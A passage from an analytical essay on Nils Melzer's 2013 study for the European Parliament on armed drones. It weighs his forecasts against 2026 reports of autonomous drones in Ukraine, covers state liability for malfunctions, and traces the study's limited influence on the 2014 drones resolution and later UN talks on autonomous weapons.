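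### The forecast and the drones of 2026

Melzer wrote that fully autonomous drones did not exist and were unlikely to exist for several decades without a leap in technology. His source, the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey, called them "hope ware". The US Air Force expected that by 2047 drones could make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input.

Drone makers in the war in Ukraine began by automating the last part of an attack, because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can hit a target after losing its pilot, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a January 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting. The Washington research institute CSIS estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*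 that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

When a drone attacks without a link to its operator, a person has still picked the target, and Melzer's definition of a human-controlled weapon allows the drone to guide itself there. However, he also requires attackers to suspend a strike if the target surrenders or the expected civilian harm becomes excessive, which nobody can do once the link is lost.

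Around the start of 2026, the *New York Times* still knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Later that year, there were reports of drones that also chose their targets. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukraine's Hornet drone could select its own target inside Russian-held territory.

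In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had been tested two years earlier on a mission to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later surveyed the area, and the victims appeared to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim comes from one man in the drone business. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

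The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The investigators could read the code and said it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator sent it towards a petrol station, where it was to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank. Kramer (2026), who reported the story for the *New York Times*, writes that it crashed into a wall and exploded before it could do so.

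These findings come from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Its reporters saw two similar drones, however, and photographed the computers inside. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

By autumn, Ukraine was preparing to buy such weapons. Its defence ministry tested whether drones from seven companies could detect and strike moving ground targets without a pilot, and recommended six for purchase, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). In September, a Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it, though it relied on a map people had drawn, as Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone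 AI picked its own target and struck it*. In November, Ukrainian intelligence reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that could search for and choose targets, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons.

If even some of these reports are accurate, weapons that meet Melzer's definition of full autonomy arrived decades earlier than he expected. But his forecast was about a drone that could understand an unpredictable situation and reach a conclusion in line with the law. His definition does not require that ability, and none of these reports describes a drone that has it.

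The drones in the 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy described them, did not distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones at all. The people who chose the area had to make sure that it contained only lawful targets, and a wounded or surrendering soldier there would have died with the rest. The attack would fail Melzer's test, and also Boothby's, since he excluded attacks on people. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's training could at best have helped it find a propane tank. It could not have determined from the tank's shape whether the tank was a military target, and a petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object. People chose to attack the station, so the drone's autonomy is not the only legal problem with the attack. The Ukrainian tests measured whether drones could hit moving targets, which does not address Melzer's objection that drones cannot recognise what they are forbidden to attack.

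Melzer's legal argument has held up better than his forecast that full autonomy was far off. He made this forecast because he assumed that full autonomy needed something close to human judgement. An army willing to do without that judgement can build an autonomous drone with a cheap computer and a camera.

### Who is responsible for a malfunction?

If an armed robot attacked civilians because of an unexpected fault, the state using it might plead *force majeure*. This plea excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, for example when bad weather forces a state aircraft into another country's airspace.

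Melzer rejects, in most cases, a state's plea that a malfunction excuses its breach of international law. A state cannot use this plea if its own negligence caused the harm, if it knowingly accepted the risk, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the malfunction from the system's known limits. The plea never excuses a breach of peremptory norms, the fundamental rules from which no state may depart. Melzer thinks these arguably include the right to life and the principle of distinction. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay compensation.

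Melzer also denies that a robot could be an independent party whose actions are not the state's responsibility. In his view, armed robots are machines that people use as weapons, however fast or autonomous they become. Liu, in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2012), placed such systems somewhere between weapons and combatants. Even then, the state would be responsible, since it is also responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. Melzer accepts that sometimes no individual will be criminally guilty, as can happen when any weapon malfunctions, but he still holds the state responsible.

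Boothby is more lenient. He writes that a state is not liable for civilian deaths in a mistaken attack caused by, for example, a malfunction of military equipment, though it may owe compensation if it failed to take feasible precautions and the harm was excessive. If he is right, some malfunctions would not break humanitarian law, so the state would not need an excuse.

Melzer leaves open whether a flaw in a weapon's own software could ever give a state the defence of *force majeure*. The cause normally has to come from outside the state, so hostile hacking could qualify. Melzer mentions that in 2011 the US Air Force found malware at the Nevada base from which it operated drones, though it said flights were unaffected. A programming error is internal, but the UN International Law Commission's commentary allows the defence in some cases where a state contributed to an unforeseeable event unwittingly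 and in good faith. The defence would be hard to use for drones that learn to recognise targets from examples. Their makers cannot predict every mistake but know that some will occur, so a state that deploys the drones has arguably accepted the risk.

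## How far did the study shape the 2014 drones resolution?

Melzer ends with three recommendations to the EU. The most pressing, in his view, is to make transparency and accountability for new weapons technologies a declared priority of EU foreign policy. The policy would also cover the use of unmanned weapons by the EU and its own member states, and any help they give to other countries. Governments could withhold some information for security reasons, but they would at least have to publish the legal standards they apply and let a body independent of the executive review alleged violations.

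At the same time, the EU should start talks between governments, supported by legal and technical experts and open to industry, civil society and universities. The governments would try to agree on the law for drones already in service, and on the legal limits and ethical reservations that might apply to more autonomous weapons. Melzer would wait for the outcome of these talks before seeking a binding international agreement or a non-binding code of conduct to restrict the development, spread or use of certain unmanned weapons. Its content would depend on what the governments had agreed.

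Melzer wanted talks because he thought parts of the law were unsettled. He listed seven contentious questions, including whether states may act in self-defence against armed groups in other countries, where humanitarian law applies, and how much autonomy the ban on indiscriminate weapons allows. Less than ten months later, Parliament took a position on all three in its resolution.

### The vote

The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, according to its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). Five political groups had tabled it jointly: the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists, the Liberals, the Greens and the Left. The resolution is not binding. Security policy belongs to the member states, and Parliament can only urge them to act.

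The European Parliament's *Användningen av bestyckade drönare* (2014), which contains members' explanations of their votes, shows opposition from both left and right. Inês Zuber, a Portuguese member of the Left, voted against the text because it did not condemn American killings and, in her view, gave future ones an appearance of legality. Adam Bielan, a Polish Conservative, said he was in the minority that did not criticise drones at all. Charles Tannock, who had objected to the idea of a resolution at the April 2013 hearing, now thought a UN convention might be necessary.

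The European Parliament's *Utilisation de drones armés* (2014), the French version of the adopted text, lists the study among the documents members took into account. It also lists three reports by UN special rapporteurs, a statement by the UN Secretary-General, the hearing, and conclusions by EU leaders on a European drone programme. Parliament calls the study "its study", although the study's disclaimer attributes the opinions to Melzer alone.

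Almost all of the resolution's wording comes from the *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), which Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Danjean and colleagues tabled on 25 February. Members then added one recital (a lettered paragraph in the preamble) as a reminder that the EU budget may not pay for military operations. Its wording is identical to that of a recital in the Left's own motion.

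### Transparency for other countries

Melzer and Parliament agreed that states using armed drones should explain their legal basis for doing so, that courts should be able to review strikes, and that victims of unlawful strikes need a remedy. But Melzer wanted the EU to start with its own members, whereas Parliament asked it to promote transparency "on the part of third countries". Within Europe, Parliament asked only for information about EU spending on drone research and for human rights impact assessments of future projects.

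Parliament left out the part of Melzer's recommendation that would have constrained European governments. The omission mattered in 2014 because Britain already used armed drones, and seven member states had asked the European Defence Agency to study jointly producing an aircraft that could strike military targets. The day after the vote, Anthony Dworkin of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote in Just Security's *The Political Support and Divisions Behind the European Parliament Resolution on Drones* that all member states would almost certainly agree with the clause on third countries.

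The two texts are closer on assistance. Parliament called on member states not to carry out unlawful targeted killings or "facilitate such killings by other states", which follows from Melzer's account of state responsibility. This demand was sensitive because, as Dworkin noted, Britain, Germany and Denmark had recently faced lawsuits or public controversy over claims that their intelligence services were complicit in American killings. The Greens had gone further in *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (Lochbihler, Cronberg and colleagues, 2014), which referred to reports that US bases in Germany and other member states had been instrumental in some of the killings. The five groups left that reference out of the joint text.

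The resolution also leaves out Melzer's most specific findings. It does not mention signature strikes, follow-up strikes or the practice of counting all men of fighting age as combatants. Richard Howitt, a British Socialist, had questioned the legality of signature and follow-up strikes in the debate before the vote, so Parliament was aware of both issues.

### Strikes without consent

In recital E, Parliament declared that drone strikes "outside a declared war" violate international law if neither the state where they take place nor the UN Security Council has consented. Kevin Jon Heller, whose article on signature strikes Melzer cites, mocked the phrase the same day in *Now That's a Broad Reading of the Jus Ad Bellum!* (Opinio Juris, 2014), writing that no state had formally declared war since the Soviet Union did so against Japan in August 1945. Some readers suggested later examples, such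 as Iran and Iraq.

The legal objection holds whoever is right about the history. Michael Schmitt, who then taught at the US Naval War College, argued in *A Step in the Wrong Direction*, published on Just Security, that the facts determine whether there is an armed conflict, whatever the parties declare. Melzer says the same, so members could have avoided this mistake by following the study.

The phrase appears in none of the separate motions from the centre-right, Liberals, Greens, Left or Conservatives, so it must have come from the Socialists' motion or from the negotiations between the groups. Ana Gomes, a Portuguese Socialist who signed the joint motion, referred in the debate to places without a "declared" armed conflict. That fits a Socialist origin, but by then she could have been repeating the joint text.

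The recital's more serious fault is that it omits self-defence. Read literally, it would forbid a state attacked by its neighbour from striking back with a drone without a declaration of war. Members probably meant only that self-defence does not justify strikes on armed groups in countries that are not responsible for the groups' attacks. Schmitt rejected that position but did not find it unreasonable, since states can abuse claims of self-defence and the International Court of Justice had shown unease about extending the right to such cases. He preferred to allow strikes where the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Dworkin thought many EU governments would agree with Schmitt.

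Melzer leans towards the same view but treats the question as open. His analysis left Parliament free to argue for the stricter rule, but did not support presenting it as settled law without mentioning self-defence.

### Killings in "non-belligerent states"

Recital F states that human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing in all situations, and Melzer agrees. It then states that humanitarian law does not permit the targeted killing of people "located in non-belligerent states". The second statement combines two questions that Melzer treats separately: whether the person may be attacked, and whether the attacker may use force in that country.

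Schmitt separates the two questions in the same way. He adds that if a neutral state fails to stop one side from using its territory for the war, the other side may enter to end that use. Dworkin applied the recital to NATO, which was then fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan. If the recital confined such a conflict to one country, NATO could never target a Taliban fighter in Pakistan, and he doubted that all European governments would accept this.

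The narrower view that the ICRC took in 2015 gives the recital some support. If law enforcement standards apply to a fighter who has moved to a country outside the conflict, a drone strike on him would rarely be lawful. But the ICRC presented that view as its position in a continuing debate, which Parliament did not acknowledge.

In the centre-right's *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Gahler and colleagues (2014) wrote that humanitarian law does not permit the targeted killing of people "who are not combatants, wherever they are located". This is incomplete, because civilians can also lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but it is much closer to Melzer's study because it depends on the person's status. The groups instead chose the wording in the Green and Liberal motions, which contradicts the study on this point.

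### When a state must investigate

According to recital C, states must promptly and independently investigate allegations that a drone strike has killed civilians. If the allegations prove correct, states must identify and punish those responsible and give the victims' families access to redress, including compensation. Schmitt objected that an allegation alone does not create a duty to investigate, and that human rights law and humanitarian law have different requirements. Dworkin expected some governments to resist a duty to independently investigate every civilian death, for example when the target was an enemy fighter in an armed conflict.

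Melzer would have avoided part of this criticism, because he exempts most attacks on undisputed military targets. He is closer to Parliament on allegations. In a footnote, he quotes UN principles that call for investigating all suspected unlawful killings, including cases where relatives complain.

The larger problem is that Parliament's wording demands punishment for civilian deaths without first requiring a finding that the strike was unlawful. An attack on a military target may lawfully cause some civilian deaths if they are not excessive, so proof that civilians died does not prove a crime. Melzer makes reparation depend on a finding that the strike was unlawful.

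Schmitt also criticised recital D, which quotes the ban on violence intended mainly to spread terror among civilians. He knew of no credible evidence that any drone strike had that purpose. Melzer cites the same treaty paragraph but quotes the preceding sentence, which prohibits attacks on civilians. That rule fits his evidence because an attacker can break it without intending to terrorise anyone.

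### Where the ban on autonomous weapons came from

Parliament called on member states, the Council and the EU's foreign policy chief to ban the "development, production and use" of fully autonomous weapons that can strike "without human intervention". In *European Parliament resolution a first*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed this call, which it believed was Parliament's first for such a ban.

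Melzer concluded that existing law already prohibited the use of fully autonomous drones, given the technology of 2013, but he wanted governments to agree on the permissible level of autonomy before they restricted any weapons. Parliament demanded a ban without waiting for such an agreement. Its ban covered development and production as well as use, and applied to all fully autonomous weapons, not only drones. Parliament did not define "fully autonomous" or adopt Melzer's distinction between "automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a defence system such as C-RAM.

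The groups' own motions give some idea of how the clause came about:

| Group | What its motion proposed on autonomy |
|---|---|
| Liberals | Ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons |
| Greens | Work towards a ban on research, development, procurement and export of "fully automatic" systems that strike without human intervention |
| Centre-right | Make it illegal for drones to take lethal decisions autonomously |
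| Left | No separate clause, but a convention banning all armed drones |
| Conservatives | Nothing |

The adopted clause combines the demand in the Liberal motion, *Predlog resolucije o pravnem okviru za uporabo oboroženih brezpilotnih letal* (Neyts-Uyttebroeck, Ludford and colleagues, 2014), with the closing phrase of the Greens' motion. The match makes those two motions likely sources but does not prove that they were. They also share three other demands in the same order, so the two groups may have been working from a common draft. The Socialists had their own motion and could have contributed either phrase.

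The Liberals' three terms had already appeared in the 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on the "development, production, and use" of these weapons. Melzer cites that report, but he writes of restricting "development, proliferation and/or use". The wording of the ban therefore seems to come from the campaigners rather than from him.

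The Greens/EFA group said in *EU Parliament hits out at illegal use of drones* (2014) that its members had initiated the resolution. They may have done so, but the group's own motion was weaker on this point than the final text.

In the debate of 26 February, recorded in the European Parliament's *Stosowanie uzbrojonych dronów* (2014), speakers from several groups opposed autonomous weapons, some more firmly than others. Maria Eleni Koppa, a Greek Socialist, found it unacceptable even to discuss developing them. Howitt, from the same group, wanted Parliament only to express scepticism. Michael Gahler, a German Christian Democrat who supported armed drones, said a human, not an algorithm, must always decide whether an attack complies with international law. His argument comes closest to Melzer's reasoning, though he did not mention Melzer.

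### What the citation is worth

The centre-right, Liberals, Greens, Left and Conservatives all cited the study in their own motions but drew incompatible conclusions. In *Proposition de résolution sur l'utilisation de drones armés*, Lösing, Meyer and colleagues (2014) cited it while demanding a ban on all armed drones, which Melzer considers lawful weapons. In *Propunere de rezoluție referitoare la utilizarea dronelor înarmate*, Tannock, Van Orden and Karim (2014) cited it while praising the precision of drones and welcoming investment in them. Because the two motions cite the study alongside opposing demands, the citations are not evidence that it influenced either.

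No speaker in the debate named the study. Sarah Ludford, a British Liberal, recalled the hearing at which Melzer had presented it, but she quoted another expert, Ben Emmerson, on the danger of putting a secret service in charge of a campaign of warfare.

The case for a smaller influence is stronger. The study was the only document in the resolution's list with "robots" in its title, so it may have encouraged members to include autonomous weapons in a text about drones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also published a summary of the study's findings on autonomy in June 2013. But members had other reasons to take up the subject. States had debated it at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and by the time of the vote 13 of the 28 EU countries had stated a view. The resolution would have been more accurate if members had followed the study closely, and they would probably have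 passed much the same text without it.

### What became of the recommendations

Parliament mainly asked for an EU common position on armed drones. Dworkin thought the EU was unlikely to adopt one, because every member state would have to agree. Britain and France, among others, did not want to sign anything that seemed to accuse the United States of breaking international law, and some governments had already blocked attempts to discuss the subject.

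Three years after the resolution, the EU still had no common position on armed drones. The European Parliament's *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones* (2017), published by the same policy department as Melzer's study, noted that Parliament had repeated its request for one several times. The Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the paper says that the EU did not regulate the use of armed drones, although several member states had developed, bought or used the technology. The summary warns that these states might adopt the broad American reading of the law in their own counter-terrorism operations. It recommends a Council decision to prevent this, but none appears to have followed.

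In October 2016 the United States, joined by more than 40 other countries, issued a short declaration on the export and use of armed drones. It is the nearest thing to Melzer's code of conduct for armed drones, but it is not binding and mostly restates that existing law applies.

Parliament returned to autonomous weapons in another non-binding resolution on 12 September 2018. It asked for a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, and for international negotiations on a binding ban. This request was closer to Melzer's approach than the 2014 clause because it relied on talks between governments, though Parliament had already decided what the talks should achieve. The EU did adopt one binding rule, in its 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful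 human control over strikes on people. The rule does not stop member states from developing such weapons at their own expense.

The talks Melzer wanted on autonomy have taken place at the UN, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2013, before Parliament voted on the resolution, states agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014 under a French chairman. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

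The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In 2023 the states asked it to draft elements of an instrument without first deciding whether the instrument would be binding, a question Melzer had also left open ten years earlier. Many governments grew impatient, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations in New York, with Russia among those against. The expert group's deadline was the convention's Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. The talks produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons in the twelve years before that conference.
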